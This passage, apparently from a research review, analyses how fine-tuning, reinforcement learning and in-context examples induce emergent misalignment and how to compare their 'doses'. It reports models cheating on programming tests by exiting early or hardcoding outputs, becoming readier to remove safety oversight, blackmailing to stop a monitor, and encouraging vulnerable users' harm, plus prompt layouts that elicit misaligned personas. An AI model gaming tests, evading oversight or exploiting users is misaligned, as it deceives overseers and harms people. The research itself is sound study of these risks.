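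Misalignment on the same 44 questions also depends on which narrow behavior the model learns. Another model in the o3-mini family learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks, yet it scored 0% on the questions. So did a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat from demonstrations. The o3-mini model did become more deceptive about tools it lacked and more willing to remove safety oversight, but the 44 questions don't measure either behavior.

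### One transition's worth of training

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives a cleaner view of how training stops. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions failed. The model could still pass by exiting before the tests ran or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The system prompt described both tricks and gave an example of each. Each run made one pass through the problems, in 24 steps with a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of 0.0001.

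The runs that learned to cheat did so almost 100% of the time by the end of training. Their misalignment rose as they learned to cheat, while runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. Jose and Stastny measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from Petri, a tool in which one model stages conversations to provoke bad behavior and a judge model scores the transcripts. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for a legal violation.

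Cheating took off at different times in different runs. Jose and Stastny argue that a run that began cheating at step 8 still received about as much training in cheating as one that began at step 16, although it had twice as many steps left. Once every answer in a group cheats successfully, the advantages are close to zero and the model stops updating. Each run therefore receives about one transition's worth of cheating updates, whenever the transition happens.

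A simplified model shows why. Suppose that the model either cheats, with probability p, and earns 1, or answers honestly and earns 0. Let x = ln(p / (1 − p)) be the log-odds of cheating. The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to x is p(1 − p), so plain gradient training without division by the standard deviation gives

dx/dt = c · p(1 − p)

for some constant c. Setting c = 1 and solving for the time taken gives the following:

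| Change in the cheating rate | Increase in log-odds | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 2.4 | 95 |
| 10% to 90% | 4.4 | 27 |
| 90% to 99% | 2.4 | 95 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 2.3 | 905 |

The rate of cheating shows little visible change for most of early training, then rises quickly, and then training nearly halts. A rise from 1% to 99% increases the log-odds of cheating by 9.2, regardless of when it starts. The start depends largely on luck, because the model must cheat in some early groups. Dividing by the standard deviation and using an optimizer such as Adam shorten the slow phases, but neither can get an update from a group whose rewards are all equal.

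Jose and Stastny also have some direct evidence for this. Before reinforcement learning, they trained another version of Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as compatible with good behavior, hoping to prevent the later misalignment. This version started cheating sooner, with nearly every run cheating after 10 to 15 steps, so it spent more steps at full reward. Its misalignment stayed flat from then until the end of training.

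Fine-tuning can keep increasing misalignment after a model has learned the task, as it did when DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained to write insecure code. A yes-or-no reward gives any two successful cheats the same score, so it acts as built-in early stopping. If researchers fine-tune one model for hundreds of steps past the point of learning and train another by reinforcement learning until its reward saturates, only the first model gets extra training.

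### Equal reward, unequal misalignment

Jose and Stastny's results rule out treating one transition as a standard dose. The version trained on documents ended with scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the version without them. Because these ranges don't overlap, a permutation test on four runs against five gives its lowest possible p-value, 0.008.

Part of this gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents had made the model much more likely to blackmail. When Jose and Stastny left out the blackmail scenario, the document-trained version's score rose from 0.298 to 0.432 during training. This was four times the ordinary version's rise, from 0.265 to 0.298, although both had fully switched to cheating. When they closed the loopholes in the tests, the document-trained version ended at only 0.334, so cheating accounts for most of its rise. Jose and Stastny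 suggest that the documents strengthened the model's association between cheating and misalignment instead of weakening it.

The system prompt used during training also made a large difference to alignment. In some runs, it told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests, or that cheating was helpful in this case. Those models also learned to cheat, but ended up about as aligned as models that never had. The educational version of the insecure-code dataset had a similar effect on GPT-4o.

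These results suggest that a paper on misalignment from reinforcement learning should report the reward curve, the number of answers per group and the share of groups with mixed results, because the number of steps means little without them. It should also report the cheating rate at each checkpoint, the step at which cheating rose sharply, and results for runs in which it never did. An average over successful and failed runs would mix models that went through the full transition with models that went through almost none of it.

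### Safety training limits what the model samples

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a behavior only after the model samples it, which may explain why safety training seemed to matter for o3-mini but not for GPT-4o. In the simplified model above, fine-tuning on a bad answer raises the log-odds of bad behavior at a rate proportional to 1 − p, while reinforcement learning raises them at p times that rate, or p(1 − p). If safety training reduces the chance of a bad answer to one in a thousand, fine-tuning still starts at almost its full rate, but reinforcement learning starts a thousand times slower than fine-tuning.

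*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) makes this argument and supports it with experiments on simulated users. In the environment most relevant here, the model acts as a therapy chatbot for people with problems such as heavy drinking. Another model predicts the user's satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 10, and GRPO uses that score as the reward. Half the users want encouragement for their harmful behavior, and the other half are open to changing it. Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more the trained model encouraged harm among the first half.

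Larger chat models exploited these users less (ρ = −0.84 between size and harm). To test whether size or safety training explained this, Eshuijs and colleagues also trained the base versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Qwen1.5, which had not gone through chat and safety training. The base versions became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while the chat versions of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't explain the protection, but weaker evidence that safety training does, because chat models are also trained to follow instructions.

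The way researchers choose answers for training also affects whether a model learns a harmful strategy. An earlier study of similar environments collected 160 conversations at a time, one per prompt, and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a single rare, harmful answer could enter the training data if it scored well. In the GRPO runs, each answer was compared with only four others to the same prompt, so a harmful strategy had to turn up regularly to become more common.

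Samples from the starting models did not predict how much exploitation they would show after training. The Qwen chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began without measurable exploitation, but the 4-billion one ended with more than even the smaller models. The starting model's samples could still determine the outcome, since Eshuijs and colleagues drew only 100 per starting model in each environment. A behavior with a probability of 0.1% would be absent from 100 samples about 90% of the time. A full training run draws about 1,500 answers for users who want encouragement, so the same behavior would appear once or twice on average.

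They also calculated how improbable harmful answers were relative to safe ones under each starting model, which can detect differences too small to show up in samples. In two other environments, larger models became *more* exploitative during training, and this measure did not predict the reversal. Some of the protection must therefore depend on how the model responds to training, or on cues in the environment, rather than on the overall probability of harmful answers at the start.

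Eshuijs and colleagues also conclude that off-policy training bypasses the protection, but they infer this from the mechanism, since all of their runs used GRPO. They measured harm only in the training environments, so the experiments don't show whether safety training limits the spread of misalignment to unrelated questions.

### Does sampling explain the o3-mini result?

Two of Wang and colleagues' observations fit the explanation well. First, fine-tuning supplies the bad answers, so how likely a model was to give them beforehand should make little difference. It made little difference for GPT-4o, even though the helpful-only version was already worse before training. Second, ordinary o3-mini never earned much reward for wrong health advice, but the helpful-only version did. We would expect this if safety training had made dangerous medical answers too rare to reinforce. But the ordinary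 model's failure was a single run, and training can collapse for other reasons.

In the other three domains (insecure code, wrong legal advice and wrong advice about cars), both versions of o3-mini eventually reached the maximum reward. Safety training didn't prevent the ordinary version from sampling these answers, so a shortage of them can't explain why it ended up less misaligned than the other version.

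The explanation could still work if safety training affects which kinds of wrong answers a model samples. A safety-trained model might give dry, mistaken advice about brakes, while a helpful-only model might tell the user to drive recklessly. The grader could reward both answers for inaccuracy, but only the second would reinforce malice. Similarly, larger models in the therapy experiments often earned high rewards with fairly harmless answers, such as asking the user questions. Researchers could test this for o3-mini by scoring the rewarded training answers for malice separately from accuracy, then comparing the safety-trained and helpful-only versions.

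Safety training's apparent protective effect may come partly from the rule for choosing checkpoints. Refusals count toward the 15% limit on the looser measure of incoherence. If the safety-trained model refused more of the test questions, it would have reached the limit sooner, and Wang and colleagues would have reported an earlier, less misaligned checkpoint. Comparing both versions of the model at the same in-domain rate would help settle this.

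The contrast may also have little to do with the training route. OpenAI may have given o3-mini safety training that is harder to undo than GPT-4o's, or safety training may work differently in a model that reasons before it answers. The existing results can't separate these possibilities, because no version of either model went through both routes.

A direct test would take a safety-trained and a helpful-only version of one model and train each with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with reinforcement learning on the same questions. It would also fine-tune the safety-trained version on the rewarded answers that the helpful-only version had sampled. If the gap in misalignment between the versions disappeared, the likely cause would be the difference in the answers they sampled. If the safety-trained version were still less misaligned, the cause would have to be how it responds to the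 same answers.

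## In-context examples: number, presentation and starting model

Papers usually measure in-context dose in shots, the number of examples in the prompt. But shots aren't equivalent to training examples, and the same number of shots can have very different effects.

### Why shots don't convert into training examples

In-context examples affect the model only while they are in the prompt, and they must fit in the context window, the largest amount of text the model can read at once. Chlon and Huang (2026) show in *When Thoughts Become Memory* that the window limits how much information the model can gain from the examples.

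A prompt also has no real equivalent of a second pass over the data. Researchers can repeat the examples in the prompt, but each copy takes up more of the context window. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, where they taught artificial languages to 18 open models. Both methods used the same example strings, but fine-tuning made 50 passes over them, while the prompts repeated them between 1 and 16 times. Since passes and repetitions have no common unit, Ghosh and colleagues compared each method at its best setting. That is a reasonable way to find out which method teaches more, but for misalignment it would mean comparing the most misaligned model each method can produce, which doesn't measure the effect of a given dose.

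Long prompts can also cause trouble before the context window is full. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) placed whole training sets in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash. For the largest sets, they used only one document in eight, because some documents overlapped and the model had more trouble as the prompt grew. The datasets that produce emergent misalignment through fine-tuning are large by this standard. The harmful answers in Liu and colleagues' experiments are about 33 words long, so 6,000 of them would total about 200,000 words, even without the questions.

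Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used the same examples for in-context learning and for fine-tuning on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The six tasks were simple, such as giving the opposite of a word or doubling a number. The table gives average accuracy.

| Examples | In the prompt | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
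| 4 | 77.7% | 70.4% |
| 16 | 89.3% | 87.9% |
| 32 | 89.6% | 89.8% |

Four examples helped more in the prompt than as training data, but 32 examples helped equally either way. So a conversion rate between prompt and training examples calculated at four examples would be wrong at 32.

Two methods that perform equally well on a task can also perform differently outside it. In the same study, a small fine-tuning update reached 88.2% accuracy, close to the 89.3% from 16 in-context examples. When the prompt was reworded, accuracy stayed at 89% with in-context examples but fell to 48% after fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues found a sharper contrast with facts about fictional celebrities. The data gave each name before its description, and the test gave a description and asked for the name. The model almost always answered correctly with the data in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning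 on them. Ghosh and colleagues, however, found that the two methods did equally well on languages related to the one in the examples.

None of these experiments involved misbehavior, so we can't tell from them which method spreads misalignment further. But they are a good reason not to treat equal amounts of data as equal doses.

### The first reported rates

In 2025, Nikita Afonin and colleagues published the first in-context results, with misalignment rates of 2 to 17% for medical and security examples and zero for insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein interpret these rates as a ranking of domains, in which a weak intervention is enough if the examples are already close to general misalignment. Their own fine-tuning results are consistent with this, since medical advice affected many more of their open models than insecure code did.

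Schreiber and Goldstein's summary doesn't give the number of in-context examples behind each rate, so the zero for insecure code could mean that such examples never cause misalignment or that Afonin and colleagues used too few. There were also few test questions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list Afonin and colleagues' work among studies that used roughly 50 or fewer. With 50 questions and one answer to each, a rate of 2% is a single bad answer. Sampling more answers per question makes the rate for those questions more precise, but it doesn't show how the model would behave on other questions.

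The ranking of domains may also differ between models. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples from one domain at a time, 40.0% of its answers were misaligned after finance examples, 27.0% after sports examples and 4.7% after medical examples.

### How evidence from examples adds up

A theory of in-context learning could explain how the rate should change with the number of shots. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the examples as evidence about which persona the assistant has. Their account has four steps:

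1. Before any examples, the model has some log odds b of answering as a given persona would. For a psychopathic persona, b is well below zero.
2. Each example that fits the persona adds evidence. An ideal reasoner would count equally informative examples equally, so the total evidence would grow in proportion to the number of shots, N.
3. Language models gain less from later examples. Following earlier studies, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example adds an amount proportional to 1/n^α, where α is between 0 and 1.
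4. Adding up N such amounts gives approximately γN^(1−α), where the constant γ reflects how strongly the examples point to the persona.

The result is

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

The full formula also includes a term for activation steering (adding a vector to the model's internal activations). This term is zero when only the prompt changes.

The log odds convert to a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). As evidence grows steadily, p follows an S-shaped curve, staying near 0%, rising quickly and then levelling off near 100%. The persona becomes more likely than not once the number of examples, N, exceeds (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

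Suppose, for illustration, that b = −8, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. These are invented values, not ones fitted to a model.

| Shots | Evidence | Log odds | Chance of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | −5.2 | 0.6% |
| 16 | 4.0 | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| 32 | 5.7 | −2.3 | 8.8% |
| 64 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 50.0% |
| 128 | 11.3 | 3.3 | 96.5% |

Doubling the number of shots multiplies the evidence by √2. Going from 32 to 64 shots adds 2.3 to the log odds and raises the rate by 41 percentage points, whereas going from 8 to 16 raises it by about one point. One study could therefore report almost no effect with 16 shots, while another study of the same model reports a very large effect with 64.

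The starting model mainly affects b in the formula. If b were −4 instead of −8, the model would reach 50% at 16 shots rather than 64. Without any examples, it would give the persona's answer 1.8% of the time with b = −4 and 0.03% with b = −8, a difference that a short test could easily miss. Safety training that makes a persona rarer at the start should therefore increase the number of shots needed to bring it out, but according to this formula, enough shots would still bring it out.

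Bigelow and colleagues tested the account on three harmful personas (psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic) and two nihilistic ones. They asked the model whether a given statement was something it would say, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model. They used up to 128 examples, with 100 random sequences for each setting. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. Models from two other families, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, gave similar results. A 70-billion-parameter Llama also fitted the formula, but it took on the personas after only a few examples.

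These correlations are weaker evidence about larger doses than they look. Bigelow and colleagues held out some steering strengths when they fitted the formula, but no numbers of shots, so the test doesn't show that the curve holds beyond the range they measured. Other formulas may fit equally well. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a different Bayesian law that matched existing ones in accuracy.

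A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the examples and the test questions came from the same persona dataset, so the curve describes something like an in-domain rate. It doesn't measure how many examples of bad financial advice it takes before a model gives bad answers about friendship or politics.

### Same answers, different presentation

Liu and colleagues measured misbehavior on unrelated questions and varied how the prompt presented the same harmful answers. They drew ten separate sets of eight harmful answers about finance, and ten more about extreme sports, and put each set in two kinds of prompt. In the first, each answer followed a user's question as an example of the assistant's behavior, and the prompt ended where the assistant's next answer would begin. The second presented the answers as documents to consult, in the same order but without the users' questions.

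Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 test questions under each prompt, which gave 640 answers per presentation in each domain. Garbled answers counted toward the total but not as misaligned.

| Domain | As behavior to continue | As documents | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points (22.0 to 41.6) |

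Human graders who didn't know which prompt had produced each answer found the same gap.

Some of the 64 questions concern money or physical danger, so part of the effect could have been ordinary in-domain misbehavior. Liu and colleagues removed every question related to finance, physical risk, health, crime or acutely vulnerable people. On the remaining 35, the rates for examples of behavior were 28.6% after finance and 31.4% after sports, so almost all of the effect remained. The gap also appeared with four different text formats.

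The choice of examples mattered too. All ten sets produced a gap in each domain, but its size ranged from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports. With 64 answers per set, chance alone would typically spread ten results over about 18 points, so some of this variation probably comes from what the examples contained. A finance study that used only one set of eight examples could therefore have reported an effect as small as 11 points or as large as 41.

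Liu and colleagues next tested which part of the presentation mattered. They presented the same eight finance answers in eight ways, with two responses to each of the 64 questions.

| How the prompt presents the eight answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Examples of the assistant's behavior | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Documents without their heading | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers marked as bad examples | 0.0% |
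| Questions and answers marked as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of the assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, plus a request to continue in the same manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, plus a request to continue in the same manner | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect by itself. The rate of misaligned responses rose when the prompt presented the harmful answers as a pattern to continue. Asking the model to continue in the style of safe documents of similar length produced no misaligned responses, so harmful content was also necessary. These results are consistent with Afonin and colleagues' explanation, as Liu and colleagues summarize it, that safety training competes with the model's tendency to follow its context.

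Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the examples with a description of a misaligned persona. In the finance version of this test, 68.8% of responses were misaligned when the prompt contained the description alone, compared with 41.4% when it contained eight examples of behavior. Describing a persona is a different intervention from giving examples, but the result is a reason not to treat the number of examples as a measure of a prompt's strength.

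Two prompts that both seem to show the assistant's own behavior can have very different effects. On 35 new questions, chosen from sets designed to bring out bad traits, 53 to 68% of Gemini's answers were misaligned when the examples were inside a single message. When the harmful answers appeared as the assistant's real earlier turns in the conversation, with no request to continue, the rates were 4.8% for finance and 1.0% for sports. Adding the request raised them to 52.4% and 45.7%. The description "eight shots" could refer to either arrangement.

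The results may differ because these prompts set the model different tasks. Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction-following could explain their findings, since a model that follows instructions will behave badly when asked to continue bad behavior. This explanation is strongest for prompts that explicitly make such a request. Prompts without one are more relevant for comparisons with fine-tuning, because fine-tuning data normally contain no instruction to extend the bad behavior to other subjects.

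Even allowing for the difference in task, the number of shots is a poor measure of dose. With the harmful text and the number of examples fixed, the misalignment rate on unrelated questions ranged from about zero to more than 30%, even without an explicit request. Fine-tuning has a similar problem, since GPT-4o's misalignment after training on insecure code depended on whether the users in the data had asked for insecure code.

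### More shots, less misalignment

Liu and colleagues varied the number of finance examples from 2 to 64 and found that broad misalignment fell at the higher numbers, which should not happen if it follows the S-shaped curve. About 40% of Gemini's scored answers were misaligned with two, four or eight examples, compared with 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64. When the examples were false beliefs instead of harmful advice, the rate rose from 3.3% with two examples to 16.1% with four, then stayed between 9% and 18%.

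Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the decline in finance could come from the particular examples they added or from the length of the prompt. They also saw more refusals with longer prompts, possibly because a long list of reckless advice makes it easier for the model to detect that something is wrong. Bigelow and colleagues could not have measured refusals, since they compared only "Yes" with "No".

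The finance results also suggest that two examples may be enough to produce nearly the full effect in Gemini. If so, most of the increase happens well before eight examples, and researchers can learn little about the model's response to a small dose by comparing 8 with 16. They would need results for zero and one example, with several sets at each number, to find out where the increase begins.

### Which starting models respond

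The gap in misalignment between examples of behavior and documents depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after finance examples and 12.5% after false-belief examples, but never after the corresponding documents. Kimi K2.5 gave them 6.2% of the time with false-belief examples and 1.6% with finance examples, the latter about the same as with documents. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers with either examples or documents.

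The zeros come from a test with only 32 answers per condition. A model with Kimi's 6.2% rate would give no misaligned answers in such a test about 13% of the time. The test can therefore rule out an effect as large as Gemini's in these three models, but not a small one.

Models can also differ in which messages they imitate. Liu and colleagues placed the harmful answers in the assistant's earlier turns or in a tool's output, and asked the model to continue in the same way. Gemini did so in both cases. Grok's rates were 35.2% for finance and 19.0% for sports when the answers came from the assistant, but below 2% when they came from a tool. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of presentation separately for each model.

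The open models are especially useful for comparing routes because other researchers have fine-tuned some of them on similar data. With eight finance examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no misaligned answers that passed the coherence filter. In experiments by Rao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning on risky financial advice made the same two models misaligned. So fine-tuning can misalign a model that in-context examples don't, at least at the doses these studies used.

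More examples didn't close this gap in the open models that Liu and colleagues tested further. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was still at 0% with 128 finance examples. Qwen3-32B reached 9.6% with 128 sports examples, but it also reached 7.7% when the same answers appeared as documents. Most of the open models refused or became incoherent instead of adopting the reckless pattern.

Ghosh and colleagues saw a related difference with artificial languages. Different models performed similarly after fine-tuning, but their in-context learning performance varied widely. Emergent misalignment after fine-tuning also varies a lot between models, so we can't assume that in-context results always vary more. But an average in-context rate over several models would not be very informative, because it would depend mostly on how many models like Gemini the researchers had included.

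### What an in-context dose must specify

A paper should give the number of distinct examples, any repetitions, and the total length in tokens, since eight programs take up much more of the context window than eight short pieces of advice. It should also say where the examples came from, how the researchers chose and ordered them, and how many independent sets they tried. Results for each set would let readers separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their content.

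Researchers should describe how the examples were presented in as much detail as how many there were. They should report whether the examples appear in one message or as real conversation turns, whether the users' questions are included, and whether the prompt includes an instruction to continue the pattern. They should also give any system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation). For commercial models, they should add the exact version and the date of use, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

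Finally, researchers should test several shot counts, including zero, and measure the in-domain rate at each one. Liu and colleagues' main experiment used only the 64 broad questions, so it shows that eight examples can affect answers on unrelated subjects, but it did not measure how strongly they changed Gemini's advice about finance or sports.

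## Matching by effect: in-domain behavior and distance from the starting model

Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and in-context examples share no unit of dose, so researchers have to match them by effect. They can bring all three to the same in-domain misalignment rate and then compare the out-of-domain rates. They can also bring all three to the same distance from the starting model, usually measured as KL divergence.

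Even when the doses of two methods are measured in the same unit, a comparison at equal doses can depend on when training stops. Askin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary fine-tuning and with on-policy distillation, in which the model learns from a misaligned teacher model's feedback on its own answers. After one pass each over the data, average misalignment was 31.9% with fine-tuning and 34.8% with distillation. After three passes each, it was 33.5% and 42.2%, so the gap had tripled.

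### How to match in-domain rates

Suppose researchers want to know whether rewarding bad medical advice makes a model more broadly misaligned than fine-tuning on it does. They could proceed as follows:

1. Choose one starting model and keep a set of medical questions out of training.
2. Run each route at several doses, for example by saving checkpoints or varying the learning rate. For in-context examples, vary the number of shots.
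3. At each dose, use the same judge to measure the share of bad answers on the reserved medical questions and on questions from other domains.
4. Compare the out-of-domain rates of doses that produced the same in-domain rate.

Researchers need to test each route at several doses because single runs of two routes will rarely end at the same in-domain rate. If one run reaches 90% and the other 30%, they need to estimate how the first route would have behaved at 30%.

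### A line on the probit scale

For supervised fine-tuning, there is a simple rule that often works. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the two rates lie close to a straight line once both are on the probit scale. This scale replaces a rate p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on the standard normal curve that has a share p of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. The line is

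Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

The intercept α sets the out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is 50%. The slope β is the change in the out-of-domain rate for each unit change in the in-domain rate, both measured on the probit scale.

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families. In one set of experiments, they trained the models on unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested each model on the other topic and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repair and social life. In another set, they trained the models on sycophantic answers, which agree with whatever the user believes. They varied the learning rate from 0.00000001 to 0.01 and changed the number of examples and passes, the batch size and other settings, mostly on the largest model.

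A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite probit value, so they used (k + 0.5) / (n + 1) as the rate for k bad answers out of n.

For each pair of training and test domains, one line was fitted to the runs from all five models. R², the share of the variation the line explains, was at least 0.9 in all 14 main pooled fits. Changing the training settings mostly moved a model along the line. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, the slope varied by no more than 0.13 across the weight decay values tested (weight decay discourages large weights). A heavier dose of fine-tuning therefore tends to raise both rates together, and researchers can correct for this.

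### A worked example

For example, a hypothetical line has an intercept of −0.8 and a slope of 0.5. An in-domain rate of 90% is 1.28 on the probit scale, so the predicted out-of-domain value is −0.8 + 0.5 × 1.28 = −0.16, which converts back to a rate of 44%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| In-domain rate | On the probit scale | Predicted out-of-domain value | Predicted out-of-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate ÷ in-domain rate |
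|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.44 | 7% | 0.75 |
| 30% | −0.52 | −1.06 | 14% | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.67 | 25% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 1.28 | −0.16 | 44% | 0.49 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.36 | 64% | 0.65 |

Suppose one run has an in-domain rate of 90% and an out-of-domain rate of 44%, while another has 30% and 14%. The first misbehaves about three times as often outside its training domain, but both runs lie on the line relating the two rates. The whole gap comes from how strongly each model learned the narrow behavior, so the runs don't differ in breadth.

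Suppose a third run has an in-domain rate of 30% and an out-of-domain rate of 25%. Its out-of-domain rate is 11 points above the line, and a run on the line would need an in-domain rate of 60% to reach 25%. The third run is therefore broader than the other two, even though the first gives more bad answers outside the training domain.

Dividing one rate by the other is a poor substitute because two runs on the same line can have very different ratios. In the last column, the ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.42 as the in-domain rate rises from 10% to 60%, though it is almost the same at 30% and 90%.

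### How well the line predicts a new model

To test whether the line could predict results for a model it wasn't fitted to, Mukherjee and colleagues left out one of the five models at a time, fitted the line to the other four and predicted the missing model's out-of-domain rates. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than always guessing the left-out model's own average would have. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviors.

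That error is nearly as large as the third run's 11-point distance from the line in the example above. If the third run used a different model from the first two, the change of model could explain the distance. The distance would be better evidence of extra breadth if all three runs used the same model and the line was fitted to other runs of that model. Lines fitted separately to each model had a median R² of 0.93 for unsafe advice.

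Pooling can also hide differences between models. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on extreme sports and tested them on medicine, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had a slope of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. The pooled fit for this pair still had an R² of at least 0.9. The wide range of learning rates probably raised the R², because some models barely changed and others changed a great deal, and any two measures that both rise with training will be strongly correlated over such a range.

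The test domains were also fairly similar to the training domains, since all of them were requests for advice. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more easily to new topics than to new tasks, so a line for advice requests may not hold for summarizing or for open questions about a model's goals.

The rates depend heavily on the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues measured in-domain rates of up to 98% with their main judge, but no more than about 25% when they scored the same answers with the alignment and coherence prompts from the original insecure-code study. The slopes were similar across judges, between about 0.56 and 0.70, but an in-domain rate of 25% under one judge was not equivalent to 25% under another. Researchers therefore can't match runs from two papers on their published in-domain rates unless both papers used the same judge.

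### Equal in-domain rates with different breadth

Mukherjee and colleagues showed that the slope depends on which layers are fine-tuned, so matching can distinguish between interventions. They trained only three consecutive layers of each model. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of domains. From medicine to home repair, for example, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three.

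In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slope for the last three layers was typically 0.28 lower than the slope for the whole model, more than twice the largest change from weight decay. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the out-of-domain rate stayed close to the in-domain rate either way.

They also checked the result without a fitted line. They paired first-layer runs with last-layer runs that had the same model and training settings, except for the learning rate, and in-domain rates within two percentage points of each other. They chose the pairs before looking at any out-of-domain results, so that they couldn't favor pairs that supported their conclusion.

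| Comparisons included | Number | Last-layer run had the lower out-of-domain rate | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,450 | 63.2% | −2.0 points |
| Both in-domain rates at least 50% | 376 | 94.4% | −28.2 points |

When in-domain misbehavior was rare, neither version misbehaved much in other domains, so the two differed little there. Researchers who compare two routes only at weak doses could easily miss a large difference in how broadly misbehavior spreads at stronger doses.

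Which of two routes has the higher out-of-domain rate can even depend on the in-domain rate at which they are compared. Suppose fine-tuning follows the invented line above, while reinforcement learning follows one with an intercept of −1.0 and a slope of 0.9. At an in-domain rate of 30%, the predicted out-of-domain rates are 14% for fine-tuning and 7% for reinforcement learning. At 90%, they are 44% and 56%. Neither route is broader at every in-domain rate, so a paper should compare them at several.

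A training penalty can keep misalignment within the trained domain. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, models trained with a penalty on changing their behavior in other domains gave bad medical advice but no misaligned answers to general questions.

These results give researchers two more things to hold fixed across routes, namely which layers they train and whether they apply a penalty. If either differs, they may mistake its effect for an effect of the route. The penalty could easily differ because many reinforcement learning setups include one by default.

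### Using the method across routes

All of Mukherjee and colleagues' lines come from supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning and in-context examples might follow the same lines, different lines or no line. Researchers should therefore measure several doses of each route and fit each route separately before comparing them.

In the same study, Mukherjee and colleagues also produced unsafe advice by activation steering instead of training. Unlike the slopes from fine-tuning, the slopes from steering were noisy and showed no consistent trend from early to late layers. How a behavior spreads can therefore depend on how researchers induced it.

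#### Different narrow tasks

In-domain rates are comparable across fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and in-context examples only if they induce the same narrow behavior. The o3-mini model that cheated on about 80% of programming tasks gave no misaligned answers to Wang and colleagues' 44 questions. We can't compare it with a model that gives bad medical advice 80% of the time, because the relationship between misbehavior in one domain and misbehavior in another differs for each pair of domains. Even within one domain, an 80% rate means less if the questions make bad answers easy to give.

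The training domain also affects which test questions count as out-of-domain. Domingues and colleagues remove the questions that match the training domain, then drop any type of misbehavior with fewer than 100 questions left, so a model trained on code and a model trained on medicine answer different sets of questions. A comparison between them should use only the questions that remain for both.

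In reinforcement learning, the grader may reward inaccurate advice while the judge counts only dangerous advice, so a model can earn the maximum reward and still have a modest in-domain rate. Researchers should therefore match routes on the judge's score for reserved questions, never on the reward.

#### Rates near 100%

Matching is hardest when nearly every answer earns the reward, and reinforcement learning often continues until that point. On the invented line, in-domain rates of 98% and 99.5% predict out-of-domain rates of 59% and 69%. A test with a few hundred questions can't reliably measure the 1.5-point difference in-domain, yet it corresponds to a 10-point difference out-of-domain.

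A perfect score causes another problem, because the correction for it depends on the number of questions. If all 256 answers are bad, the corrected rate is 99.8%, and the invented line predicts an out-of-domain rate of 74%. If all 44 answers are bad, the corrected rate is 98.9% and the prediction is 63%, which is 11 points lower only because the test is shorter.

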